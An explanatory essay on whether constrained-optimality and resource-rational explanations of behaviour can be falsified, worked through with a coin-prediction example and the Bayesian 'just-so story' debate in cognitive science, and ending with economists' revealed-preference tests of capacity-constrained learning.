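# Can constrained-optimality explanations be falsified when a neural network's resources are exactly known?

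## What is a constrained-optimality explanation, and what would count against one?

A constrained-optimality account explains a system's behaviour by showing that it is the best the system could do within its limits. The theorist states an objective, an environment and a set of limits, such as a small memory or little time to act, and then works out the best behaviour those limits allow. If the system behaves that way, the objective and the limits together explain why. Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists have built such accounts of people and other animals, often to explain errors that a perfect reasoner would not make. Artificial neural networks are a newer subject, and they are attractive because engineers choose a network's size and can state it exactly.

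A toy case shows the pattern. Someone picks a coin from a bag in which every bias, from always tails to always heads, is equally common, and tosses it over and over. Before each toss a predictor gives a probability of heads. The penalty is the squared error, so a forecast of 0.7 followed by heads costs 0.09. The predictor can store only the last $k$ symbols of the sequence. If $h$ of those are heads, the best forecast is

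$$\frac{h+1}{k+2}.$$

A predictor with complete memory should use the same formula but count every toss. This gives the unconstrained optimum, the best possible forecast regardless of how much computation it needs. The constrained optimum is the best forecast that a $k$-symbol memory permits, and the two can differ greatly. After seven heads followed by three tails, complete memory gives 8/12, or 0.67, while a predictor with $k=3$ stores only the three tails and should forecast 1/5, or 0.20. That is the best forecast available from three tails, although an observer who expected 0.67 would call it a mistake.

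### Rational analysis and its ingredients

These accounts descend from rational analysis, a method the psychologist John Anderson set out in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990). He started from the problem the mind has to solve and derived the best solution, rather than positing mental mechanisms and predicting behaviour from them. Anderson's (2025) encyclopedia article *Rational Analysis* lists the steps: specify the system's goals, model the environment to which it has adapted, assume as little as possible about computational limits, derive the optimal behaviour, compare it with the experimental literature, and repeat the process if the predictions are inaccurate.

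Memory is one of his most developed cases. If memory suits its environment, people should recall an item more readily the more likely they are to need it. Anderson and Lael Schooler estimated these odds from *New York Times* headlines, reasoning that a reader has to retrieve what each word in a headline refers to. The statistics resembled those assumed in the formal model and led to predictions that matched qualitative effects in human memory, though Anderson adds that the early databases were too small for quantitative predictions. Using headlines to estimate the environment independently of the memory experiments provides a much stronger test than choosing an environment to fit the experimental results.

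Many rational analyses derive the optimum with Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's plausibility before seeing the data (the prior) by the probability of the data if the hypothesis were true (the likelihood). The entry on Bayesian models in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with grey clouds on a summer day. Sun is the most common of the three possibilities, followed by rain and then forest fires, but grey clouds are much more likely with rain or a fire than with sun, so rain is the most probable explanation.

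Beliefs alone do not settle what to do. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, add a loss function $L(s,a)$, the cost of taking action $a$ when the true state is $s$, and a decision rule, which turns an internal response $x$ into an action. With prior $\pi(s)$ and likelihood $l(s\mid x)$, the optimal rule is

$$\delta(x)=\arg\min_{a}\sum_{s} l(s\mid x)\,\pi(s)\,L(s,a).$$

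In the coin problem, the prior is the mix of coins in the bag. For a coin that lands heads with probability $\theta$, the likelihood of $k$ stored symbols with $h$ heads is $\theta^h(1-\theta)^{k-h}$. With a flat prior, the posterior mean of $\theta$ is $(h+1)/(k+2)$, which is the forecast with the lowest expected squared error.

Changing any ingredient changes the optimum. Suppose most coins in the bag are nearly fair, so that the formula adds ten imaginary heads and ten imaginary tails instead of the one of each it adds for the flat bag. The best forecast after three tails is then 10/23, about 0.43, with the same memory and evidence. According to Rahnev and Denison, researchers running perception experiments usually assume that observers adopt the experimenter's prior and loss function and that sensory noise follows a bell curve. They treat these assumptions as a starting point and grant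 that some will be false in particular experiments.

### From the best behaviour to the best program

Rational analysis in its early form had little to say about the machine. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, put the machine into the definition of the optimum. A perfectly rational agent, on their definition, follows

$$f_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{f} V(f,\mathbf{E}),$$

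where $\mathbf{E}$ is a set of environments with a probability for each, $f$ is any function from past observations to actions, and $V$ is the expected value of the results. The maximum ranges over every such function, including those that no real machine could compute in time. Bounded optimality restricts the search to programs:

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M} V(l,M,\mathbf{E}).$$

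Here $M$ is the machine and $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs that it can run. Some program always attains this standard by construction, since the optimum is chosen from the programs in $\mathcal{L}_M$. But an optimum can be well defined and still yield no prediction, because nobody can work it out. Russell and Subramanian give the example of tournament chess on a computer with eight megabytes of program memory. The possible programs are finite in number, so at least one has the best expected score, but they say they are not ready to name it. The coin predictor's optimum is easier to find, because its "programs" are the functions of $k$ binary symbols and the formula above gives the best one.

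Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, carried the definition into psychology. They ask the theorist to specify a bounded machine, a utility function and the environment to which the machine has adapted, which they distinguish from the environment in which its behaviour is observed. The same distinction applies to a trained network, which has adapted to its training data but may be tested on something else. If the three-symbol predictor is tested on fair coins, it will still forecast 0.20 after three tails, which is exactly right for the bag but poor for a fair coin.

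Resource-rational analysis adds an explicit cost of thinking. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a brain $B$ in a single situation, leaving out some of their conditioning terms, as

$$h^{*}=\arg\max_{h\in\mathcal{H}_B}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(t_h,\rho,\lambda)\big]\Big).$$

$\mathcal{H}_B$ contains the heuristics that the brain can execute, and $u$ is the utility of the outcome. The cost depends on how long the heuristic runs ($t_h$), the resources it uses ($\rho$) and the cost of those resources per unit of time ($\lambda$). Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, cognitive development and learning have mostly solved this equation beforehand, so people don't have to solve it in their heads. If the model fails, their method has the researcher revise the assumed problem or the assumed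 limits and derive a new model, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

### A limit or a price

Bounded optimality with a fixed list of programs sets a hard limit on computation, so programs outside the list are unavailable however high the stakes. A penalty term instead allows more computation when the stakes justify it. Lieder and Griffiths's equation contains both, with the limit in $\mathcal{H}_B$ and the penalty in $\lambda$. They are easy to confuse because they can produce identical behaviour over a narrow range of conditions.

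In the coin problem, the best $k$-symbol predictor pays on average

$$\frac{1}{6}\left(1+\frac{1}{k+2}\right)$$

per toss. The sixth comes from the coin's own randomness, which no memory can remove, and the rest from not knowing the bias. Suppose now that memory has no ceiling but each stored symbol costs 0.007 per toss. A third symbol lowers the average penalty by 0.0083 and is worth having. A fourth would lower it by only 0.0056, so the predictor stops at three and behaves exactly like one that can hold no more than three. Then multiply the penalty for error by four. The predictor that pays for memory should now store eight symbols, while the one with the hard limit carries on with three. Anyone who wants to know which kind of constraint is at work has to vary the stakes.

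A penalty for using a resource also cannot always reproduce the effect of a hard limit on it. Russell and Subramanian prove that, for a simple class of agents with a known deadline, the best program is the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time. With a fixed penalty per second instead, it is the rule with the highest quality after subtracting the penalty. One of their numerical examples has three rules, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. A six-second deadline selects the five-second rule, but no fixed penalty per second makes that rule the outright winner. Quality rises by exactly 0.1 per second, so a smaller penalty favors the seven-second rule and a larger one favors the two-second rule.

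An explanation that penalizes memory use must also specify how much error is equivalent to one unit of memory. A description of the machine will often give the amount of memory but not this conversion rate.

### The parts of a neural network

An artificial neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It computes in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function and passes a new list to the next layer. The network's depth is the number of layers, and its width is the length of the list each layer passes on. Precision is the number of bits that store each number; sixteen bits can represent at most 65,536 different values.

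Networks that process sequences often use attention, which lets the calculation at one position use a weighted mix of information from other positions. Such a network's context length is the number of symbols it can take in at once. During training, an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the training loss, the average penalty on the training data. This algorithm has the same role as evolution and learning in Lieder and Griffiths's account, and whether it finds the optimum is an open question in each case.

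A network's weights usually stay fixed after training, but its performance at a task can still improve from examples within a single input. This is called in-context learning. For example, when a network trained on many coins receives tosses of a new one, its forecasts can start near one half and move towards that coin's bias as tosses accumulate. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Bayes' rule is the optimal solution to such problems, so a network that solves one well is probably approximating it.

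Limiting the context to three symbols fixes $k=3$ by design, before anyone looks at a forecast. But how much of that context the trained network uses can only be determined by measurement.

### What would count against the account

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must rule something out. In working terms, a constrained-optimality account is falsifiable if it yields a prediction that the theorist fixed before seeing the data, that the data could contradict, and that rival accounts do not share. The sequence of seven heads and three tails shows how much hangs on the order of events. These are the best forecasts for each size of memory:

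| $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

If the theorist knows that $k=3$, the account allows only one forecast, and a forecast of 0.50 refutes it. If the theorist picks $k$ after seeing 0.50, a memory of six symbols makes that forecast optimal. A forecast of 0.33 fits two different memories. The account still rules out some forecasts, such as 0.90, which fits no choice of $k$. But if the theorist can also choose what is in the bag, with $a$ imaginary heads and $b$ imaginary tails instead of one of each, the best forecast becomes $(h+a)/(k+a+b)$. This can take any value between 0 and 1, so no single forecast could contradict the account.

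A free parameter is a quantity that the theorist sets by fitting the behaviour to be explained. An account with free parameters can still be tested as long as the data outnumber them. Whatever the values of $a$ and $b$, the forecasts for windows with no heads, one, two and three must rise in equal steps, and the order of symbols inside the window must make no difference. A predictor that breaks either pattern is not the constrained optimum for any bag of this family. These patterns also help distinguish the optimum from rival accounts. A leaky average, which gives each symbol slightly less weight than the one that follows it, lowers its forecast after a run of tails just as the three-symbol optimum does, so a lowered forecast favours neither. But the three-symbol optimum for the original bag is 2/5 after both heads-tails-tails and tails-tails-heads, while the leaky average is higher when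 the head came last.

An auxiliary assumption is a claim that the theorist needs in order to derive the prediction but is not trying to test. For a trained network, the obvious one is that training reached the constrained optimum. This assumption can rescue an account from a failed prediction even though it has no value to tune. Suppose the three-symbol network forecasts 0.30 after three tails. Either the account is wrong or training stopped short of the optimum, and the theorist cannot tell which from the forecast alone.

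For $k=3$, the lowest possible loss, or average penalty, is exactly 0.20. If a network reliably scores below that on fresh coins from the same bag, it must be getting information from outside the three-symbol window, so the stated limit is false. If it scores above 0.20, it has missed the optimum, and the excess equals the average squared distance between its forecasts and the best ones. At 0.21, for example, the forecasts are off by about 0.1. The loss on those sequences therefore measures the same thing as comparing the forecasts directly, and it cannot serve as separate evidence that training succeeded. Training for longer, or again from different starting weights, can provide that evidence. If the gap closes, it was due to incomplete or unlucky training. If it stays open, the theorist can blame the training method or add another limit to the explanation, but a limit whose size is chosen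 to fit the gap is one more free parameter.

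## Why are such explanations called just-so stories?

In Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories* (1902), the elephant has a trunk because a crocodile once pulled its nose. Each tale invents a past to explain something every child already knows, so no tale can turn out wrong. Critics of evolutionary biology later borrowed the title for accounts of a trait's usefulness whose only evidence is the trait itself. The psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis applied it to models of the mind in *Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience* (2012). They argued that researchers can alter priors, likelihoods and utility functions (loss functions with the sign reversed) in so many arbitrary ways that they can "explain almost any behavior as optimal".

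Calling an explanation a just-so story conflates three complaints: that it could have fitted any behaviour, that the theorist built it after seeing the data, and that a different explanation fits equally well.

An account of the coin predictor can have one of these faults without the others. If someone proposes a three-symbol memory only after seeing the forecast, the account comes too late but isn't too flexible. If a theorist proposes an account beforehand but leaves the contents of the bag open, it is too flexible. Even if the theorist fixes everything beforehand and turns out to be right, a leaky average may fit the forecast equally well.

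### Adjustable priors and costs

Zednik and Jäkel, in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, describe a laboratory task that illustrates the theorist's freedom. An experimenter shows white bars one at a time and asks whether each belongs to category A or category B. The lengths in each category follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, centred on 10 cm for A and 12 cm for B. The categories are equally common and every mistake carries the same penalty, so the best policy is to answer B whenever the bar is longer than 11 cm. Real participants often favour one answer.

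Suppose a participant's dividing line sits at 11.5 cm. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that the participant gives the categories before seeing a bar, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ the costs of misclassifying a bar from each. A bar of length $x$ favours B over A by a factor of $e^{2(x-11)}$, which puts the best dividing line at

$$x^{*}=11+\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p_A\,c_A}{p_B\,c_B}.$$

A line at 11.5 cm is therefore optimal if the fraction is about 2.7. The fraction could have this value because the participant believes that 73% of the bars come from A, or because they mind misclassifying an A-bar 2.7 times as much as misclassifying a B-bar. Any dividing line is optimal for some value of the fraction, which is the complaint about flexibility. The two explanations also predict exactly the same answers, which is the complaint about rivals.

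A second condition removes much of this freedom. In it, the experimenter makes A-bars three times as common as B-bars and gives the participant time to learn this. A participant who merely had a false belief about the categories should now settle at 11.55 cm, while one with unequal costs should settle at 12.05 cm. The second session can therefore contradict either explanation, even if a theorist chose it to fit the first session.

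Bowers and Davis were thinking of published models. Their reply to critics, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, discusses the Bayesian Reader, a model of word recognition by the psychologist Dennis Norris. The model treats a reader as combining evidence from the printed letters with a prior for each word. Norris used the word's frequency as the prior, and added that the prior could include other factors, such as the age at which people learn a word, if they were needed to explain the data.

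Some pairs of words are equally common in print, but people learn one in childhood and the other much later. If the prior is word frequency and the print is equally clear, the model predicts that people will recognise both words equally fast. If they recognise the childhood word faster, the theorist can add age to the prior, and the model again describes readers as near-optimal. To explain how people tell words from non-words, Norris first assumed that memory holds "virtual nonwords" for comparison, and later adopted another method. Bowers and Davis observe that the claim that word identification is near optimal stayed the same through the revisions. The two-word comparison could refute the version with the frequency prior, so that version is falsifiable, but neither result would refute the claim of optimality.

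Their motion example is a 2002 model by Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson, which explains certain visual illusions with a prior that favours slow speeds. In a simplified version, an observer who measures a speed $v$ should perceive $v/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the variance of the sensory noise divided by the variance of the prior. Faint patterns give noisier measurements, so they should seem slower. An object moving at 10 degrees per second should look like 8 if $r$ is 0.25 and like 5 if $r$ is 1. Suppose the model predicts 5 for a faint pattern, but observers report 6.5. Adding a function that converts physical contrast into perceived contrast can lower $r$ to 0.54, which makes the model fit the report.

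Weiss and colleagues did add a function of this kind, which they called gain control, to match human performance better. Bowers and Davis complain that it was not a core part of the theory, while the article's title advertised optimal percepts. The complaint is fair about the fit, because a match that the function was added to improve is not evidence for the function. But in the simplified version no value of $r$ yields a perceived speed above 10, so a report of 11 would contradict the model whatever the function. "Almost any behavior" is therefore too strong here. And if physiologists had measured the contrast function separately, adding it would not have made the model less testable.

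### When the theorist has already seen the data

Matt Jones and Bradley Love attacked Bayesian models in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). According to Hahn's summary in *The Bayesian boom* (2014), they argued that modellers rarely use measurements of the environment or data about mental processes, so little constrains the models, and that many models only restate existing theories of mechanism. Such a restatement fits the old data because the old theory did, so the fit gives no reason to prefer the Bayesian version. In 2013, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to models that researchers had built after seeing the data. They also complained, as Zednik and Jäkel report, that researchers use "optimal" and "rational" too often and in too many senses. A theorist who chooses a sense of "optimal" after seeing the results has in effect added a free parameter.

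When a theorist builds a model late, readers can't tell how many other formulas the theorist tried. The timing alone is not a fault, since a formula with no adjustable parts makes the same predictions whenever someone writes it down. In the earlier example of seven heads and three tails, we can count a forecast as explained if it lies within 0.05 of an optimum. The explained forecasts cover 10% of the range from 0 to 1 if the memory is fixed at three symbols, but 57% if the theorist may pick any memory from one to ten symbols. A published report that the predictor is optimal with six symbols looks the same whether the theorist chose six before seeing the data or after trying the rest.

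Hahn defends the Bayesian models by separating flexibility from vagueness. A vague theory leaves unclear what would count as a failure, whereas a flexible one gives exact predictions for each setting of its parameters. Her example of a flexible model is Anderson's account of how people sort unlabelled objects into categories. After $n$ objects, the prior probability that the next one starts a new category is

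$$P(\text{new})=\frac{1-c}{(1-c)+cn},$$

where $c$ is a free parameter called the coupling parameter. With ten objects already sorted, the probability is 0.19 if $c$ is 0.3 and only 0.04 if $c$ is 0.7. Researchers can run the model over the whole range of $c$ and compare the results with human sorting. When Pothos and colleagues did so, Hahn notes, rival models did better.

She also points to Bayesian models with no adjustable parameters. In experiments from the 1960s, participants judged which of several bags a handful of poker chips had come from. Suppose there are two equally likely bags, one with 70% red chips and the other with 70% blue, and twelve draws with replacement yield eight red chips and four blue. Bayes' rule gives the mostly red bag a probability of 0.97, and any other answer is suboptimal.

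Hahn's examples show that some Bayesian models can be falsified. They are weaker evidence that a model of an everyday ability can be, because outside the laboratory the theorist doesn't know the relevant probabilities, as an experimenter who knows the contents of the bags does. Hahn also says that sorting objects need not count as inference, and that when it doesn't, the Bayesian model has no special claim to be the rational one.

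### A framework and its models

The main reply to Bowers and Davis, *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, appeared in the same journal. In it, Griffiths, Chater, Norris and colleagues distinguish a model, which makes specific assumptions to account for a specific phenomenon, from a theoretical framework, which is a general perspective with a set of tools for making models. Experiments can refute a model, but a framework lasts as long as it keeps leading to new predictions that experiments confirm, and it fails when its models need constant patching. They credit the philosopher Imre Lakatos with the fuller treatment of this idea, and they place quantum mechanics and the germ theory of disease in the same position as the Bayesian framework.

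They also deny that Bayesian models are unusually flexible. Someone who models the mind with a neural network chooses its architecture, learning algorithm, starting weights and training set. A Bayesian has to declare the priors, likelihoods and utilities, which makes those choices easier to criticise.

The Bayesian Reader is their example as well. People recognise common words faster, and the advantage grows roughly with the logarithm of frequency. Builders of network models had put that logarithm in because it fitted the data. In the Bayesian Reader it follows from the prior. Suppose a reader responds once the odds in favour of a word reach a threshold $T$. The odds are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, so the evidence must supply

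$$\log T-\log(\text{prior odds}).$$

For a rare word, the prior odds are nearly proportional to frequency, so each doubling of frequency reduces the evidence a reader needs by the same amount. Deriving this logarithmic relationship is better than putting it in by hand, but the derivation requires the prior to stay tied to frequency counts, and Norris had left himself free to change the prior.

Griffiths and colleagues grant that any argument for human optimality needs strong constraints on its assumptions. They cite a study in which Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum collected real distributions of various quantities and used them as priors to derive people's predictions. This directly addresses the complaint about flexibility. But they regard arguments for optimality as rare, and say that Bayesian modellers usually want to explain behaviour by its function and use the optimum as a tool for doing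 so.

Bowers and Davis answered that this was hard to reconcile with the titles of many Bayesian articles. They also denied having said that Bayesian models have more free parameters than others. Their point was that people often assume they have fewer. They largely agreed with their critics about the framework and accepted productivity as the proper test of it, but said that Bayesian modellers rarely compare their models with serious rivals. Griffiths and colleagues had listed some comparisons, including one of Bayesian models with seven non-Bayesian alternatives. Their list shows that such comparisons are possible, but not how common they are.

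The distinction between framework and model is sound, so we should not expect one experiment to refute the whole Bayesian approach. But the distinction does not protect any particular model from refutation. If a theorist patches a model after each failure, the framework's record gets worse, and the patched model still has to predict something new.

Probability matching shows why the complaint about rivals is the hardest of the three to answer. When one option wins 70% of the time and another wins 30%, people tend to choose the better one on about 70% of trials. This means they win 58% of the time, when always choosing the better option would win 70%. Wozny, Beierholm and Shams explained this as near-optimal behaviour by people who are looking for a pattern in the sequence. Bowers and Davis object that Wozny and colleagues did not consider a suboptimal adaptive network that also produces matching.

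Resource-rational analysis has since offered another possible explanation. As Lieder and Griffiths recount, Edward Vul and colleagues worked out how many mental simulations a person should run before choosing, if each takes time. A person who runs one simulation and picks the winner will choose the better option 70% of the time, which is matching. Running three and following the majority raises the success rate only from 58% to 61%, so one simulation can be the best choice even if each takes only a little time.

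All of these explanations can account for a 70% choice rate, so the rate doesn't favor any one of them. Testing people under other conditions might. If people weigh the effort of simulation against the prize, matching should fade as the prize grows. If they are looking for patterns, it should fade once they become convinced that the order is random.

Zednik and Jäkel defend the Bayesian approach as a research strategy. They describe a researcher who begins with the optimal solution and adjusts it until it approximates observed behaviour, then uses ideas from statistics and machine learning to form hypotheses about the steps the mind goes through and the brain structures that carry them out. They hold that the strategy withstands the just-so charge because it leads to testable hypotheses. They also call the adjustments "rather unprincipled" and think it likely that different researchers will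 arrive at conflicting explanations. This is a good defence of starting from an optimum, but a strategy's success at producing hypotheses is not evidence for any one of them. The conflicts they expect are also the same problem that the complaint about rival explanations describes.

### From free priors to free limits

Adding a computational limit to an account narrows the range of behaviours it allows if the limit has been measured, but widens it if the limit is chosen to fit the data. In their response to commentaries on their 2020 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Lieder and Griffiths count up to three degrees of freedom in a traditional rational model: the prior, the data a person has seen and the utility function. They say resource-rational analysis adds two more, the available resources and their costs. They welcome this because children's resources grow and mental illness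 may reduce an adult's. That is a good reason to let limits differ between people, but it doesn't show how to set them for any one person.

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus returned to the argument in *Computational limits don't fully explain human cognitive limitations* (2020). They write that "in the limit, the claim is meaningless", because a brain's architecture constrains it to do whatever it does. They add that the less vague versions explain little, and don't explain why people can recognise hundreds of schoolmates after decades yet forget a ten-digit number. They accuse Lieder and Griffiths of collecting favourable cases without asking what falls outside them.

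Lieder and Griffiths reply that a heuristic can be the best on average and still go wrong in particular situations, so isolated errors don't show that it is suboptimal. This is correct, and it is why a constrained-optimality account has to name the environment over which it averages. For the ten-digit number, they suggest that human memory may be optimal for the conditions in which it evolved. That may be true, but this reply changes the environment after a counterexample has appeared, and nobody can observe the new environment directly. On the choice of cases, they say they surveyed the field fairly and included studies that found departures from resource rationality. They concede that researchers may leave unsuccessful analyses unpublished, though they have seen no evidence of it.

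### What may count as a limit?

Bates, Sims and Jacobs (2020), in *The importance of constraints on constraints*, sympathise with resource-rational analysis but object that it "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint". The scarce resource is time in studies of decision-making, storage in studies of memory, the number of variables in studies of reasoning, and the effort of communicating in studies of language. Bates et al. warn that a theorist who can pick a new kind of limit for each topic risks overfitting and just-so theorising.

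They propose one kind of limit for all of these subjects, the amount of information a person can carry from a stimulus to a response. Engineers have a theory of the best performance at each capacity. For a quantity that follows a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, for example, a memory of $R$ bits cannot bring the average squared error below

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4^{R}}.$$

With two bits, the error is at least a sixteenth of the variance. If a theorist estimates $R=2$ from one set of stimuli and then doubles their standard deviation, the smallest possible error must become four times as large, with no parameters left to fit. A common unit lets the theorist apply an estimate from one task to another in this way, but it doesn't determine the value of $R$. A theorist who estimates $R$ separately for every task regains most of the earlier freedom to fit the data.

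Lieder and Griffiths reply that a limit on information covers only what the mind can represent. Other limits concern how much computation it can perform on a representation, and a shortage of time differs in kind from a small memory. This is a good reason not to measure all limits in a single unit. They also reject the charge of just-so theorising, saying that their method already requires researchers to base assumed limits on evidence or to test them.

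One of their replies shows how important it is to follow that rule. In *Can resources save rationality?* (2020), Mandelbaum, Won and colleagues had challenged them with a version of the size–weight illusion. Three boxes of equal size are stacked. Box A weighs 250 grams, and boxes B and C weigh 30 grams each. People lift A alone and then all three together, and report that A alone felt heavier. The commentators see no reasoning that could lead to that conclusion, with or without limited resources.

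Lieder and Griffiths respond with a Bayesian model that can end there. It assumes that people estimate an object's volume and its density from noisy impressions, pull both estimates towards typical values, and multiply them. The outcome depends on how far each estimate moves. Suppose the typical values are two boxes' worth of volume and 175 grams per box:

| How far the estimates move towards the typical values | A alone | A, B and C together |
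|---|---|---|
| Volume halfway, density a fifth of the way | 353 g | 294 g |
| Both halfway | 319 g | 348 g |

The first observer has the illusion and the second does not. So the model shows that a Bayesian explanation is possible, which answers the claim that none could exist, but it doesn't show that the explanation is true. Lieder and Griffiths call their prior reasonable, but do not say that anyone measured it or the noise. An experimenter could measure how accurately each participant judges volume and density separately, and then predict who will have the illusion and how strongly. Until someone does, the explanation has the fault of timing, and the table suggests it is also quite flexible.

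Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Sampling as a resource-rational constraint* (2020) that resource rationality helps researchers choose between models that share the same limits, but cannot settle disagreements about what the limits are. They favour a limit on the number of samples, or mental simulations, that a person draws. Lieder and Griffiths are sympathetic to sampling and agree that identifying the limits is a critical bottleneck. They note that poor performance may come from a bad strategy, scarce resources or both. To get around this, they assume that the strategy is the best available and infer the resources from the behaviour.

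A theorist can legitimately infer a six-symbol memory from the coin predictor's forecast of 0.50, but that forecast can't then also serve as evidence that the predictor is optimal. Such evidence has to come from a further observation. For instance, after six more tails, a predictor that is optimal for a six-symbol memory must forecast exactly 1/8.

The perception researcher Dobromir Rahnev objected to revising the assumed limits until the model fits. He argued that, for most laboratory tasks, researchers who do this will find some combination of limits that makes behaviour look close to rational, even if those limits do not exist.

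Rahnev's example was people's tendency to make too little use of probabilities that an experimenter states. In the bar task, suppose participants hear that 80% of the bars come from A. The best dividing line moves up by 0.69 cm, but a participant moves it by only 0.35 cm. The participant may register 80% as 67% and respond optimally to that figure, or may register 80% correctly and move the line half as far as they should. Both explanations predict the same answers, but the participant is optimal only under the first. To distinguish them, Rahnev wanted researchers to fix each person's distortion of probability beforehand and test a model with no free parameters. He found very few papers that had done so. His demand is stricter than falsifiability requires, but it is right for his example, because one free distortion can account for the one shift that the experimenter observes. Meeting the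 demand depends on whether experimental techniques can measure human limits well enough.

Lieder and Griffiths agree with Rahnev on the main point, that their analysis could not prove that people are resource-rational even if they were. They say its successes show only that the assumption is useful. They use optimality as a device for searching through possible mechanisms, and deny that it is a substantive claim about the mind. This position is coherent, and it avoids the charge that the method's central assumption is unfalsifiable, because nobody is asserting the assumption. But a researcher who treats optimality only as a search device has not yet given any evidence that people behave as they do because they can do no better.

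## Can an unknown constraint explain any behaviour at all?

An unknown constraint can explain any behaviour if the theorist can also choose the objective. It can also explain nearly any behaviour observed under only one incentive. But if the objective is known and the same constraint must hold under several incentives, even an unmeasured constraint cannot explain every behaviour, and economists have worked out exactly which ones it cannot explain.

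### Two trivial explanations

The simplest way to make any behaviour optimal is to assume that every outcome is worth the same. No observation could then show that a person chose badly. In one experiment on recognising shapes, some rounds paid nothing for a correct answer. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data without those rounds, because any answer is optimal when the prize is zero. A theorist can get the same result from a less suspicious objective by assuming that people draw satisfaction from whatever they happen to do.

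Fixing the objective removes this escape but leaves another. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2023), Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh showed people 100 balls, of which either 49 or 51 were red, and asked which it was. The two cases were equally likely. When a correct answer earned a 5% chance of winning $40, the pooled answers fell into these proportions:

| | 49 red | 51 red |
|---|---|---|
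| Answered "49" | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Answered "51" | 0.13 | 0.30 |

Participants were right 67% of the time, but anyone who counted the balls carefully would nearly always be right. A theorist who wants to call 67% optimal therefore needs a constraint. The theorist can always assume that participants could obtain exactly the information their answers reveal and could not have looked in any other way. Their performance is then the best in the feasible set, because the set has only one member. The same kind of assumption would have made 55% or 99% optimal too.

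### Using information sensibly

This explanation would not have worked for every pattern of answers. Suppose participants had answered "49" mostly when there were 51 red balls. They could have done better, with the same eyesight, by saying "51" whenever they were inclined to say "49". *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (Caplin and Martin, 2015) turned this idea into a formal condition called "no improving action switches".

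Let $P(a,\omega)$ be the share of trials on which the true state is $\omega$ and the person does $a$, and let $L(a,\omega)$ be the loss that results. (A prize is a negative loss.) The condition is that, for every act $a$ the person takes and every alternative $a'$,

$$\sum_{\omega}P(a,\omega)\,L(a,\omega)\;\le\;\sum_{\omega}P(a,\omega)\,L(a',\omega).$$

Replacing one act with another every time it occurs must not lower the total loss. Partial replacements don't count. A person might do better by replacing only some of their "49" answers, but the data don't show whether they could tell those occasions apart from the rest.

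The condition is necessary because, if a blanket replacement would lower the loss, the person made poor use of their information, whatever it was. We can show that it is also sufficient by treating each answer as the only thing the person knew. Among the "49" answers in the table, 65% were correct, so we can assume that a participant who gave that answer believed there was a 65% chance of 49 red balls. With that belief, "49" was the best answer. The same reasoning applies to the "51" answers, 70% of which were correct. Someone who had this information and always chose well would give exactly the observed answers.

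For the coin predictor, with its squared-error penalty, the condition amounts to calibration, meaning that when it forecasts 0.20, for example, heads must follow 20% of the time. A predictor that always forecasts 0.50 is calibrated for the original bag, so a theorist can call it the optimal predictor with no memory. But suppose a predictor forecasts 0.10 after three tails and at no other time. Heads follows three tails 20% of the time, so this predictor fails the condition, and no limit on its memory can make its forecasts optimal.

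### The same limit under several incentives

Dean and Neligh also offered the same people larger prizes for the same task, with a correct answer giving a 40%, 70% or 95% chance of the $40. Accuracy rose from 67% at the smallest prize to 71%, 72% and 75%. This conflicts with the claim that participants always did the best their eyesight allowed. Whatever they did to reach 75% at the largest prize must have been possible at the smallest one too, where it would have given them a 3.77% chance of winning on average instead of 3.34%.

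Capacity-constrained learning is the hypothesis that a learner picks the best option from one feasible set that does not change with the incentives. To test it in general, number the decision problems, which share the same states but have different losses. Define $G_{mn}$ as the lowest expected loss that a person could achieve in problem $m$ with the information their behaviour reveals in problem $n$:

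$$G_{mn}=\sum_{a}\min_{a'}\sum_{\omega}P_n(a,\omega)\,L_m(a',\omega).$$

The minimum is there because an act that made sense in problem $n$ may be a poor choice in problem $m$. The person keeps the information behind the old act and picks the best response to it in the new problem. The condition of no improving action or attention switches is that the actual loss in each problem $m$ must be no greater than $G_{mn}$ for any $n$. With $n=m$, this is the earlier condition about blanket replacements. When it holds, the actual loss equals $G_{mm}$, and what remains to check is

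$$G_{mm}\le G_{mn}\quad\text{for all } m \text{ and } n.$$

Caplin and colleagues prove that behaviour is consistent with capacity-constrained learning if and only if it meets this condition. The condition is necessary because the feasible set is the same in every problem. Any information a person obtained in one problem was available in the others, so it can't have offered a lower loss there than the information they chose. Researchers see only a person's acts, and the person may have known more than those acts reveal. But extra knowledge could only have made a switch more attractive, so any improvement that shows up in the acts was available to the person.

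To show sufficiency, we can build the feasible set as in the trivial explanation, from only the information revealed in each problem. With one problem, the set has one member, which is optimal by default. With four problems, it has up to four members, and each must be the best of them in the problem where it appeared. The inequalities check this, so if they hold, the feasible set is a constraint that fits the behaviour.

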